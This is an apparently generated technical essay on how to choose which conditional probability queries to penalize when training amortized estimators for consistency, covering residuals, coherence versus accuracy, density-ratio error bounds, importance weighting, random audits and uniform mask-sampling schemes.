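# Choosing which conditional queries to penalize during consistency training

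## Conditional queries and the consistency loss

Consistency training aims to make a neural network's probability estimates agree with one another. It applies to networks that answer many questions of the form "how probable is A, given B?" The equations of probability theory relate these answers, but a network that computes each one separately can violate the equations. Consistency training penalizes the violations it checks for. Even a few dozen variables allow far more questions than a training run could cover, so the procedure has to select some of them, and the selection affects which contradictions disappear.

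### Probabilities, masks and amortized estimators

A *joint* distribution over several variables, each with a few possible values, gives a probability to every complete combination of those values. If the variables are whether it rained this morning, whether the ground is wet, and whether the sprinkler ran, one combination is rain, wet ground and no sprinkler. A *marginal* probability concerns only some of the variables and is the sum of the joint probabilities of every combination that fits. A *conditional* probability, P(A|B), is the probability of A within the cases where B holds, and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B).

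A *query* is a request for the probability of some variables' values given the values of others, or given nothing. Its *mask* specifies which variables are observed and which are hidden. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022) point out in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* that any conditional probability is a ratio of two marginal probabilities, so a system that could compute the marginal probability for every mask could also compute every conditional.

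Exact answers to conditional queries quickly become impractical to compute as the number of variables grows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet given rain may be easy to compute, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over everything else that could have wetted it (snow, sleet, sprinklers, and their combinations). Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of terms in that sum.

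An *amortized estimator* is a network that outputs an estimate directly, without computing the sum. It takes in the observed values, with a special symbol in place of each missing one, and a single network handles every mask. Most of the computation happens during training, and each answer afterwards takes little; *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) defines amortization this way. The answers are approximations, and nothing in the set-up forces the approximations for different masks to be consistent with one another.

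### Rain and wet ground

Suppose such a network gives five answers about rain (R) and wet ground (W):

- P(R) = 0.3
- P(W|R) = 0.9
- P(W|not R) = 0.2
- P(W) = 0.5
- P(R|W) = 0.6

None of these looks odd alone. The sum rule, however, says that the probability of wet ground is the probability of wet ground with rain plus that of wet ground without it:

P(W) = P(R) · P(W|R) + P(not R) · P(W|not R) = 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.41

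The network's direct answer was 0.5. The product rule gives a second check, because it lets us compute the probability that it rained and the ground is wet in two ways. P(R) · P(W|R) is 0.27, but P(W) · P(R|W) is 0.30. No joint distribution could produce all five answers, so the network is not *coherent*.

The contradiction is possible because the network outputs more numbers than are needed to determine a joint distribution. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. The network's first three answers do so, and they imply that P(W) is 0.41 and P(R|W) is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, but the network produced separate values for both.

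Young, Chen and You (2023) make the same count in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* for networks that fill in blanks in text. A joint distribution over sequences of L words from a vocabulary of size V has V^L − 1 free numbers. A network that predicts any one word from all the others supplies L · (V^L − V^(L−1)), which is nearly L times as many when the vocabulary is large. A model that only predicts the next word, left to right, supplies exactly V^L − 1, so its predictions cannot contradict each other in this way, even before training.

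Trained networks give conditional probabilities that contradict each other by more than rounding error. Young and colleagues tested this on 7,431 sets of four word pairs that could fill the same gap. For each set, they used seven of the model's conditional probabilities to calculate what the eighth had to be. For the base version of RoBERTa, a blank-filling language model, the calculated value and the model's actual value differed on average by 0.836 in log probability, a factor of more than two. The researchers built the test sets automatically and expect other test sets to give somewhat different figures.

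*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi et al., 2026) applies both checks above to networks that predict one column of a table from the others. Every model failed both checks on every dataset. TabDPT was among the less consistent models on the two-route check, even though it had learned by predicting each column from the rest, which should have brought the two routes together. Fitting many conditionals to data is evidently not enough to make them coherent.

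### The residual and the loss

Training against contradictions requires a measure of their size. A *constraint* is an equation from probability theory that links the answers to two or more queries. Its *residual* measures how much the network's answers violate it, usually as the difference between the logarithms of the two sides. For the two routes to rain and wet ground, the residual is log 0.30 − log 0.27, or about 0.105, so one route's result is roughly 11% larger than the other's.

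Logarithms keep the measure useful when probabilities are tiny. A particular combination of 20 yes-or-no variables may have a probability near one in a million, so an absolute error of 0.000001 is as large as the probability itself. For this reason, *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) compares log probabilities when testing whether language models give a pair of words the same probability in either order of prediction. None of the models it examined did. The drawback of logarithms is that residuals can become very large when probabilities are close to zero, so a harmless difference between two negligible probabilities counts as a big violation.

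The *consistency loss* is the average squared residual:

consistency loss = average of r(c)², over constraints c drawn from a distribution q

*Generative Marginalization Models* (Liu, Ramadge and Adams, 2024) uses a loss of this form to train networks that output marginal probabilities directly. Its constraint is the product rule applied one variable at a time. The probability of the values so far, multiplied by the conditional probability of the next value, should equal the probability of all these values together.

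The distribution q is part of the definition, and the size of the loss depends on it. Three of the constraints in the rain example, assuming that the network's "yes" and "no" answers always add up to 1, come out as follows:

| Constraint | One side | Other side | Log residual | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule for wet ground | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.198 | 0.039 |
| Two routes to "rain and wet" | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
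| Two routes to "no rain and wet" | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.357 | 0.127 |

If the sampler draws them with equal probability, the loss is about 0.059. If it checked only rainy days, the loss would be 0.011, and training could reduce that to zero by lowering P(R|W) from 0.6 to 0.54. The sum rule would still fail by as much as before, and the dry-day residual would rise to about 0.50. Klötergens and colleagues prove that the sum rule holds if the two routes agree for *every* combination of values. Agreement on only some combinations does not guarantee it.

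### Coherence is not accuracy

If a network answers 0.5 to all five rain queries, every residual is zero. The sum rule holds, since 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5, and both routes to "rain and wet" give 0.25. The answers form a valid joint distribution, but they are a very poor description of rain because they treat "rain" and "wet" as independent.

Adding more kinds of query does not close this gap. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes the product rule among its constraints, with "A and B" as a separate question. A network that answered 0.5 to that question as well would violate the rule, because the product is 0.25, but it would be coherent if it answered 0.25 instead. A network that spreads probability evenly over all combinations satisfies any constraints one adds, because they hold for every joint distribution.

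Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran into the same difficulty in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations so that its probabilities for a statement and the statement's negation would add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to both minimizes that loss but is useless, so they added a second term that penalizes the smaller of the two probabilities, which pushes the classifier toward confident answers. The combined loss still doesn't determine which label means "true" and which means "false", because swapping them throughout leaves it unchanged. For their evaluation, they used whichever labelling scored better.

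The rain network is a less extreme case and more typical of training. It has at least two sensible repairs. It can keep its first three answers and change P(W) to 0.41 and P(R|W) to 0.66, or it can keep P(W) at 0.5, raise P(W|not R) to about 0.33 and lower P(R|W) to 0.54. Both repairs are coherent, so the consistency loss is zero for each. Choosing between them requires an anchor, which is information from outside the constraints.

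One possible anchor is data. Suppose that of 100 recorded days, 27 had rain and wet ground, 3 had rain and dry ground, 14 had wet ground without rain, and 56 had neither. These counts match the first repair exactly, so a *likelihood loss*, which penalizes a network for giving low probability to the recorded values, would be lower for the first repair than for the second. Another possible anchor is a known model, a formula that gives the relative probability of each complete combination of values but not the marginals or conditionals that follow from it. Physics provides such a formula for the states of a magnet. Liu and colleagues use data for images and text, and a known energy function for physical systems.

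Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require the training objective for their proposed predictor to reach zero only when the predictor gives the correct Bayesian answer, which is the one implied by a stated prior and dataset. A predictor with zero loss would then be correct as well as coherent. They also accept that a real network will never be exactly consistent.

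The true distribution satisfies every constraint, so if two routes disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Klötergens and colleagues use this to derive a formal lower bound on a model's error from its residual. A residual of zero gives no bound. Among the table models they tested, the more accurate ones were not reliably more consistent.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured residuals and errors in seven current language models, using questions with exactly computable answers. Within each model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But the most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a mean error of 0.34 in log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p), about four times its mean residual of 0.08.

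Removing contradictions does not necessarily remove errors. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a language model's answers until they satisfy chosen constraints. The adjusted answers satisfied those constraints better, but they did no better on constraints left out of the adjustment, and the forecasts became no more accurate. The forecaster adjusts answers without changing the model's weights, so the result bears only indirectly on training. It is still a reason not to assume that a model is becoming more accurate because its consistency loss is falling.

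### Why training has to sample

Each of N variables is either in a mask or out of it, so there are 2^N masks. A one-variable conditional has N choices for the variable to predict, and each of the other N − 1 variables is either observed or not, so there are N · 2^(N−1) one-variable conditionals. For N = 20, that is 1,048,576 masks and 10,485,760 one-variable conditionals.

These counts don't include the values of the observed variables. With yes-or-no variables, every variable other than the predicted one can be observed as "yes", observed as "no" or left out, so the number of distinct questions for N = 20 rises to 20 · 3^19, about 23 billion. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and around 10^236 masks. Computing the full average even once is infeasible, so each training step estimates the consistency loss from a small random batch of constraints.

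Drawing the batch involves three separate choices. The first is which variables are observed, which are hidden, and which the query is about. The second is what values to give them, which can matter a lot. In the rain example, the same two-route check has a residual of 0.105 on rainy days and 0.357 on dry ones. The third is which constraint links the answers.

That third choice is easy to overlook because a model can pass one kind of check while failing another. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) describes networks that predict every unknown quantity independently of the others. Summing out one quantity never changes the prediction for the rest, so these networks satisfy the sum rule automatically. But the same independence makes them fail the check that compares a prediction made after observing a value with the one implied by the earlier joint prediction.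 Sampling only sum-rule constraints would not reveal this failure.

The *query distribution* is the probability distribution from which training draws queries, or the constraints that link them. There are four main strategies for setting it. Uniform sampling gives equal probability to every mask, or to every order in which the variables could be filled in. Deployment weighting draws queries in proportion to how often the designers expect them to come up in deployment. Error-proportional sampling draws queries more often when the network's current error on them is larger. Incoherence search holds the network fixed and optimizes over the queries to find the largest residuals to train on next.

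## What a query distribution guarantees

All four strategies minimize the consistency loss, and they differ in how they weight the constraints. Write J_q for the loss under a query distribution q:

J_q = E_q[r²] = Σ q(c) · r(c)²

where E_q is an average under q and the sum runs over all constraints. What a small J_q guarantees depends on two things: whether the network can satisfy every constraint at once, and how closely q matches the queries that matter.

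### When the choice makes no difference

Suppose that some setting of the network's parameters makes every residual zero, and that q has full *support*, meaning that it gives every constraint a positive probability. No term of the sum can be negative, so J_q is zero only when every residual is zero. The minimizers of J_q are therefore exactly the settings with no violations. This holds for any choice of positive probabilities, so all query distributions with full support share the same minimizers.

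For the consistency loss alone, such a setting usually exists, because an uninformative network that spreads probability evenly makes every residual zero. When training also fits data, it minimizes something like L + λ · J_q, where L is the likelihood loss and λ > 0 is the weight on consistency. The argument then needs a stronger premise, that a single setting both minimizes L and makes every residual zero. If one exists, the choice of q still doesn't affect the minimizers.

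The argument requires slightly less than full support. The distribution q only has to cover a set of constraints that together imply the rest. For example, the complete set of two-route checks implies the sum rule.

The argument concerns where the minimum lies, but training may never reach it. A constraint with probability one in a billion is in the support, but a run that draws a million constraints will almost certainly miss it. A similar problem occurs in *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules step by step and should produce each one with probability proportional to a given reward. Their training calculates the same quantity in two ways, forwards through the construction and backwards from the finished object, and penalizes the squared difference of the logarithms. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates a GFlowNet that explores by taking a random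 step some fraction of the time, so it has some chance of producing every object. The network can still draw too many samples from a region it already fits well and misrepresent other regions of high probability.

### When the network has to compromise

A real network shares its parameters across all queries, and fitting the data may leave it unable to satisfy every constraint. The smallest example has one adjustable number t and two constraints, with residuals t and t − 1. No value of t makes both zero. If the sampler draws the first constraint with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, the loss is

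J = q · t² + (1 − q) · (t − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1 − q. At this minimum, the first constraint has an error of 1 − q, the second has an error of q, and the loss is q(1 − q).

| Weight on first constraint | Best t | Error on first | Error on second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

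Going from equal weights to 0.9 cuts the loss by almost two thirds, while the larger error nearly doubles. If these are log residuals, the second constraint's error grows from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 2.5. Two training runs with different query distributions can't be compared by their own losses, because each loss gives little weight to errors on queries that its sampler rarely draws.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze this leftover error for GFlowNets in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*. They split the residuals at any point in training into a part that small parameter changes could reduce and a remainder that has no effect on the gradient. In the example at t = 0.5 with equal weights, the two residuals' effects on the gradient cancel, so all of the leftover error belongs to the remainder. The split depends on the sampling distribution. With a weight of 0.9 on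 the first constraint, the gradient at t = 0.5 is no longer zero, and training moves t to 0.1. Hu and colleagues also prove that the remainder vanishes under any sampling distribution for standard models that store a separate number for each entry in a table, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

Minimizing the error on the worst query means minimizing the largest residual instead of an average. In the example above, equal weights do this only because the two constraints are equally sensitive to t. If the second residual is changed to 3(t − 1), equal weights give t = 0.9, with errors of 0.9 and 0.3. The largest error is smallest at t = 0.75, where both errors are 0.75, and minimizing an average gives this value only if the first constraint has a weight of 0.75. So uniform sampling doesn't generally minimize the worst error, and the weights that would do so depend on the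 network.

### Learning to infer

Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in people. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people answer probability questions with a *recognition model*, a learned mapping from questions to approximate answers, much like an amortized estimator. The model has limited capacity, so it becomes accurate on the kinds of question it is often used for and makes systematic errors on the others.

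The theory addresses an old puzzle about two opposite biases. People sometimes give too little weight to how common something is (*base rate neglect*) and sometimes too little to the evidence (*conservatism*). *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 study, in which researchers trained a neural network on a range of inference problems and varied its number of hidden units, the internal elements between input and output. With only one hidden unit, the network reproduced both biases.

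An estimator with limited capacity would learn to ignore the base rate if doing so caused little error in training. For example, suppose that base rates in the training problems lie between 40% and 60%, and that the evidence always favors one answer by 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so when the evidence favors "yes", the correct probability of "yes" is between 0.86 and 0.93. An estimator that ignores the base rate and answers 0.9 is off by at most about 0.04, so using the base rate would improve its accuracy only slightly. But on a problem with a base rate of 5% and the same evidence, it would still answer 0.9, when the correct answer is 0.32.

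Dasgupta and colleagues also tested the prediction on people, in an experiment that Gershman (2022) describes in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*. One group practised on problems in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rates were not. These participants in effect learned to ignore base rates, and they made errors on later test problems where the base rates were highly informative. Another group practised on problems with informative base rates and weak evidence, and made errors when the evidence became informative. The groups had practised on different problems and gave different answers to the same test problems, so the difficulty of the test problems can't explain the difference.

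Everyday experience seems to have a similar effect. Gershman cites a study by Cohen and colleagues (2017) in which people drew conclusions from medical test results. Their answers departed substantially from Bayes' rule when the stated numbers were implausible, such as an 80% false positive rate or a 50% base rate for pneumonia. An exact reasoner would have followed Bayes' rule whether or not the numbers were plausible.

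These results apply only partly to consistency training. The people and the small network were learning to give correct answers, whereas a consistency loss rewards agreement between answers. A single hidden unit is also an extreme restriction, and a larger network may have spare capacity. Morris (2013), in *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks*, trained a network to answer conditional queries about a model resembling a medical diagnosis system, with more than 4,000 possible observations and more than 600 hidden causes. Positive findings were more likely to be available than negative ones. The network performed well even when its assumption about this bias was incorrect, so a mismatch between training and use does not always cause errors.

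### From one distribution to another

Suppose training minimizes J_q, but the queries of interest follow another distribution p, such as the deployment distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(c) gives

E_p[r²] = Σ p(c) · r(c)² = Σ q(c) · [p(c)/q(c)] · r(c)² ≤ max(p/q) · J_q

The average error under p is at most the training loss times the largest value of p/q. If a constraint has positive probability under p but zero probability under q, that ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

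With 20 variables and one constraint per mask, a uniform q samples each of the 1,048,576 masks equally often. If deployment uses only 1,000 of those masks, all equally often, the ratio of deployment probability to training probability is about 1,049 for each mask used. A training loss of 10⁻⁶ then guarantees an average squared residual of at most 0.00105 in deployment, or a typical residual of about 0.03 (3%). That would be acceptable for many purposes.

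The guarantee for a single query is much weaker. Letting p put all its weight on one constraint c turns the bound into

r(c)² ≤ J_q / q(c)

With the same uniform masks and the same loss of 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 1.05. The residual on any one mask can therefore be as large as 1.02, so the two sides of that constraint can differ by a factor of about 2.8. The loss alone doesn't imply a tighter bound, because a network with a residual of 1.02 on one mask and zero on all the others would have almost exactly this loss. Guaranteeing every mask to within about 1% would require a loss of around 10⁻¹⁰.

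If the values of the observed variables also vary, there are 23 billion one-variable queries. Under uniform sampling, the squared residual on one of them could then be as large as 23,000, which makes the bound useless. An isolated error of that size is unlikely because networks tend to behave similarly on similar queries, but this is an assumption about how the network generalizes, and J_q does not guarantee it.

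Mixing distributions is an easy way to keep the ratio small. If half the draws come from p and half from a uniform distribution, then q gives each mask at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so the ratio is at most 2 for both. The average error in deployment and the average error over all masks are then each at most twice the training loss.

The largest ratio can be a pessimistic summary when it occurs on only a few queries. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) studies a weaker condition for the general problem of training on one distribution and testing on another. It limits the average squared ratio, E_q[(p/q)²], instead of the maximum. Suppose deployment draws uniformly 99% of the time and asks about one favorite mask the other 1%. With 20 variables, the largest ratio is about 10,500, but the average squared ratio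 is only about 106. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the error:

E_p[r²] ≤ √(E_q[(p/q)²]) · √(E_q[r⁴])

The first factor is now about 10, but the second involves the fourth power of the residual, so a few very large residuals count for far more than they do in J_q.

Hu and colleagues use the same change of distribution to bound the error of a GFlowNet's output. They measure this error by the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the network's distribution and the target are identical. In the notation used here, their result is

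divergence ≤ C · √(max(ν/μ) · J_μ)

where μ is the distribution that training samples from, and ν is concentrated on the steps or paths where the forward and backward calculations disagree about how often they occur. The factor C is at most 2 when each constraint covers a complete path. With J = 0.0001 and a largest ratio of 100, the bound is 0.2. Halving it requires a loss four times smaller, or coverage four times better. Hu and colleagues note that ν can't be computed in practice, so the bound explains why coverage matters without giving a number to check.

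Only the first of this result's two steps applies to consistency training. The step from μ to ν uses the same algebra as above, which holds for any squared residual. The step from small residuals to an accurate output depends on the reward, which gives GFlowNets a target from outside the network. A consistency loss with no anchor has no such target, so the algebra bounds incoherence but not error.

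Other work on GFlowNets bounds error using the worst residual instead of the average. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) bounds the error on every object through the largest residual over all paths. According to Hu and colleagues, Lei and colleagues (2026) prove that if no complete-path residual exceeds c, the total variation distance between the network's distribution and the target is at most 1 − e^(−2c). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of objects. For c = 0.1, the bound is about 0.18. It needs no coverage ratio, but every complete path must have a residual of at most c, and an average over sampled paths can't show that they all do.

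### Importance weights

The ratio w(c) = p(c)/q(c) is called an *importance weight*. Multiplying each sampled squared residual by its weight gives E_q[w · r²] = E_p[r²], so training can draw queries from q and still minimize the loss for p.

One reason to sample constraints unevenly is to change the objective. In the example with residuals t and t − 1, drawing the first constraint 90% of the time without weights moves the solution from t = 0.5 to t = 0.1. The other reason is to estimate the same objective more efficiently, which requires weights. If the sampler draws the first constraint 90% of the time but multiplies its squared residual by 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) and the second by 0.5/0.1 (5), the expected loss is again the equal-weight average and the solution returns to t = 0.5. The sampling probabilities then affect only the noise in the estimate.

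Whether the noise goes up or down depends on where the large residuals are. At t = 0.1, the squared residuals are 0.01 and 0.81, and their equal-weight average is 0.41. If the sampler draws both constraints equally often, each draw gives an estimate of 0.01 or 0.81. If it instead draws each constraint in proportion to its squared residual, it draws the second about 98.8% of the time, and every draw gives exactly 0.41 after weighting. This requires the residuals in advance, so in practice it can only be approximated. Without the weights, training with the same sampler would minimize a different loss that concentrates on the second constraint.

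Weights can also make an estimate much noisier. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) expresses as a fraction of the draws. If the fraction is one half, n weighted draws are worth about as much as n/2 draws from p. For a large number of draws, the fraction is close to 1/E_q[w²]. With weights of 0.56 and 5, it is 0.36, so 1,000 weighted draws are worth about 360 from p. In the deployment example with one favorite mask, where E_q[w²] was about 106, 1,000 weighted draws are worth only nine or ten.

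The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb, because it depends on the weights but not on the residuals. For the perfect sampler above, it is about 5%, even though every draw gives the exact answer. A low value is best treated as a warning that a few draws dominate the average, which is harmful unless those draws have small residuals.

In many applications, the weights are uncertain. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that corrections based on estimated ratios can be fragile, with high variance and a strong dependence on the estimation method. Consistency training has less of this problem because designers choose q and can calculate the probability of any mask drawn from it. They are still uncertain about p, since they have to predict what users will ask.

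Importance weights also may not have their intended effect in large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained classifiers with different importance weights on a range of datasets. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded as training went on if the network could separate the training examples into their correct classes. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the fading.

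The support argument suggests a similar effect in consistency training, because reweighting the residuals doesn't change the solutions if a network can bring every residual to zero. But a consistency sampler keeps drawing from a set of queries too large to exhaust, whereas a classifier sees the same finite set of examples repeatedly. If the network still has to compromise between constraints, the weighting will still affect what it learns.

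Methods that adjust q during training but don't weight the samples also keep changing their objective. Hu and colleagues point out that a change in the sampling distribution can partly cancel the preceding training step's progress. Their convergence proof for a changing sampler requires this drift to be small compared with each step's progress. They suggest keeping it small by making a fixed share of draws exploratory or by updating the sampler more slowly.

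### What a random audit certifies

All the bounds above use the true value of J_q, but training only produces an estimate. The network from the earlier example has a residual of 1.02 on one mask out of 1,048,576 and zero on the rest. An evaluation on 10,000 random masks would miss the bad one 99% of the time and give an estimated loss of exactly zero. Using that estimate in the bound r(c)² ≤ J_q/q(c) would wrongly imply that no query has any error.

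A random audit supports a more careful statement. Choose a threshold for what counts as a violation, for example a residual above 0.1. Freeze the network, draw m constraints independently, and count the violations. If a share η of all constraints are violations, the chance of seeing none in m draws is (1 − η)^m, which is at most e^(−ηm). This falls below a chosen error probability d as soon as η exceeds ln(1/d)/m. So after m draws without a violation, one can state with confidence 1 − d that

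η ≤ ln(1/d) / m

At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/m, which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calls the rule of three. With 3,000 clean draws, the violating share is at most 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) does the exact calculation for a detector of AI-written text and finds that 2,995 clean draws are enough to certify a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

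The formula doesn't depend on the number of variables, so audits remain practical even when the set of queries is enormous. But 30 variables give 2³⁰ masks, or about 1.07 billion, and even 0.1% of them is about a million. Getting the bound down to a single mask would take more than three billion draws, which is more work than checking every mask once.

The certified share of violations also depends on the distribution the audit draws from. If the audit draws masks uniformly but users concentrate on a few of them, those few could all be among the violations. By the same density-ratio argument, the violating share in deployment is at most the certified share times the largest ratio between the deployment and audit distributions. With a ratio of 1,000, a certified share of 0.1% allows a violating share of up to 100% in deployment. An audit meant to certify behavior in deployment should draw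 from the deployment distribution, or from the closest approximation designers can get.

For the confidence level to hold, *Two Conformal Constructions* requires independent draws, an audit size fixed in advance, and data not used to fit the system. An auditor who stops as soon as the results look good needs a different calculation. The 95% describes the procedure over repeated audits, not the probability that this particular network meets the bound.

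Each audit needs more draws when several are run together. For ten audits planned in advance, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* divides the permitted error probability by ten, so each audit needs about 5,300 clean draws to certify 0.1%, instead of about 3,000. A team that tests ten saved versions of a network and wants to trust every result would need this larger number. Training on the audited constraints and then reusing them as a test would invalidate the certificate.

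Finding one violation in 3,000 draws, rather than none, raises the 95% limit on the share of violations from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The audit is still useful, but its bound is weaker. The bound also doesn't limit the size of the violations. If 0.1% of constraints had a log residual of 10, they would add 0.1 to the average squared residual, far more than the loss of 10⁻⁶ in the earlier examples. An audit can bound the average squared residual only if something else, such as a floor on the network's probabilities, limits the size of the residuals.

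### Why a search gives only a lower bound

An incoherence search looks for the violations that random draws are likely to miss. In the example with one bad mask among 1,048,576, an audit of 3,000 draws has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. A search that moves toward queries with higher residuals may find it much sooner, if queries near the bad mask also have raised residuals.

The search gives only a lower bound on the worst residual. If it returns a query with a residual of 2, the worst residual is at least 2, and anyone can confirm this by evaluating the network on that query. If the largest residual it finds is 0.1, the worst could still be 10. The search may have stopped at a query whose residual is larger than its neighbors' but much smaller than the worst, or the residuals of queries near the worst one may not lead the search toward it.

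An upper bound would require checking every query or proving the bound for all of them. Checking every mask is feasible for 20 variables with fixed values but impossible for a 784-pixel image.

This matters most when training uses the search results. Suppose the largest residual found falls from 2 to 0.3 after the network trains on the queries the search returned. The network may have become more coherent, or its remaining violations may have moved to places the search doesn't reach. The search's score can't distinguish the two cases. A random audit with fresh draws can show whether violations have become rarer, but it can miss a severe violation that affects only a few queries.

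## Sampling queries uniformly

Uniform sampling does not require predicting what users will ask or searching for the network's errors. But the distribution can be uniform over masks, over the number of observed variables, or over the orders in which variables could be filled in, and training with one choice may never include queries that are common under another.

### Masks, sizes and orders

A mask over N variables has size k if it leaves k of them observed. The most literal kind of uniform sampling gives each of the 2^N masks the same probability, which can be done by tossing a fair coin for each variable. *Flow Models for Arbitrary Conditional Likelihoods* (2019) reports that masks drawn independently for each variable are common for vectors of real numbers, though the probability of observing a variable need not be 1/2.

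If a fair coin decides whether each variable is observed, nearly all masks have about half the variables observed. With 100 variables, about 96% of masks have between 40 and 60 observed, and only about 6 in 10²³ have five or fewer. A training run would almost certainly never draw one of those, so the network would get no practice answering queries with only one or two observed variables.

The usual correction is to draw the size first, with equal probability for each k from 0 to N, and then a random mask of that size. *Universal Marginaliser for Deep Amortised Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) does this directly, hiding a random number of variables between 0 and N. *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models* (2017) draws a hiding probability p between 0 and 1 and then hides each variable independently with that probability. The two procedures give the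 same distribution, because averaging over p gives a particular mask of size k the probability

∫ p^(N−k) · (1−p)^k dp = 1 / [(N+1) · C(N,k)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and C(N,k) is the number of masks of size k.

Choosing the hiding probability at random may still hide all or none of the variables too rarely. With 100 variables, the mask is completely empty less than 1% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) also uses a random hiding probability, but adds a 5% chance of hiding every candidate feature and a 15% chance of showing them all.

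Any-order models, which can fill in variables in any sequence, use a third scheme. The sampler draws one of the N! orders and a step d from 1 to N, both uniformly. The network is given the first d − 1 variables in that order and predicts the next one. The number of observed variables is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1. This is nearly the same as drawing sizes evenly, except that the scheme never observes all N variables, since that would leave nothing to predict.

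| Uniform over | Chance of size k | Chance of one mask of size k | Five or fewer observed (N = 100) | 40 to 60 observed (N = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | C(N,k) / 2^N | 1 / 2^N | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 96% |
| Sizes | 1 / (N+1) | 1 / [(N+1) · C(N,k)] | 5.9% | 21% |
| Orders and steps | 1 / N, for k < N | 1 / [N · C(N,k)], for k < N | 6% | 21% |

With 100 variables, sampling sizes evenly makes a particular half-full mask only about eight times less likely than it is when all masks have equal probability. By the density-ratio bound, the average error over all masks is therefore at most about eight times the training loss. If training instead samples all masks with equal probability, the largest ratio is about 10²⁸, so a low training loss gives no useful bound on the average error when sizes are sampled evenly.

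Large language models that fill in text in any order train in much the same way. *Learning When to Commit* (2026) gives the loss used to train two of them, LLaDA and Dream-7B. Training hides each token (a word or piece of a word) with probability t, divides the loss by t, and averages over t from 0 to 1. Without the division, a mask that hides 99 tokens would contribute 99 times as many predictions to the loss as a mask that hides one. The division gives every prediction the weight it would have under uniformly random orders. *OrderGPT* (Yang, Lyu and Hu, 2026) describes the masking and random-order objectives as equivalent.

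The schedule can still omit some mask sizes. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, analyze training in which the mask sizes match the blocks that the model will later fill in. If the model fills in 100 tokens in ten blocks of ten, training hides 10, 20, 30 tokens and so on, but never 5 or 95. Every mask of an allowed size is equally likely, but the distribution lacks full support because masks of other sizes never occur.

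*Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy* (2021) addresses a related mismatch. Its masks for images of digits include several shapes and masks that hide each pixel with probability 1/2, but filling in an image one pixel at a time also produces masks of every density in between. Training therefore overlays each mask with a second random mask, whose rate can be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

### Marginalization models

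Liu and colleagues tested uniform sampling with a consistency loss in the most detail. Their marginalization models have two networks. The marginal network takes values for some of the variables and outputs the log probability of those values. The conditional network takes the same kind of input and outputs a probability for each possible value of another variable.

The sum rule alone could train the marginal network, but each check would require an evaluation for every value of the added variable, which means 256 evaluations for one color channel of a pixel. The conditional network makes it possible to check one value at a time. The residual is

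r = log p_θ(before) + log p_φ(next | before) − log p_θ(before and next)

where θ marks the marginal network and φ the conditional one. To draw a constraint, the sampler takes a complete set of values, a uniformly random order and a uniformly random step. It keeps the values that come before that step, adds the next one, and squares the residual. The complete sets of values come from the data or from the model's own samples. Liu and colleagues advise against drawing values evenly when realistic examples occupy only a small part of the space.

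They count K^N · N! · N · K constraints for N variables with K possible values each. For ten yes-or-no variables, that comes to about 74 billion, but most of these are repeats. A check depends on which variables come before the chosen step and not on their order, and the values of later variables don't enter into it. Counting each check once gives

N · K · (K+1)^(N−1) = 10 · 2 · 3⁹ = 393,660

because there are ten choices for the next variable, two values for it, and three states (yes, no or missing) for each of the other nine.

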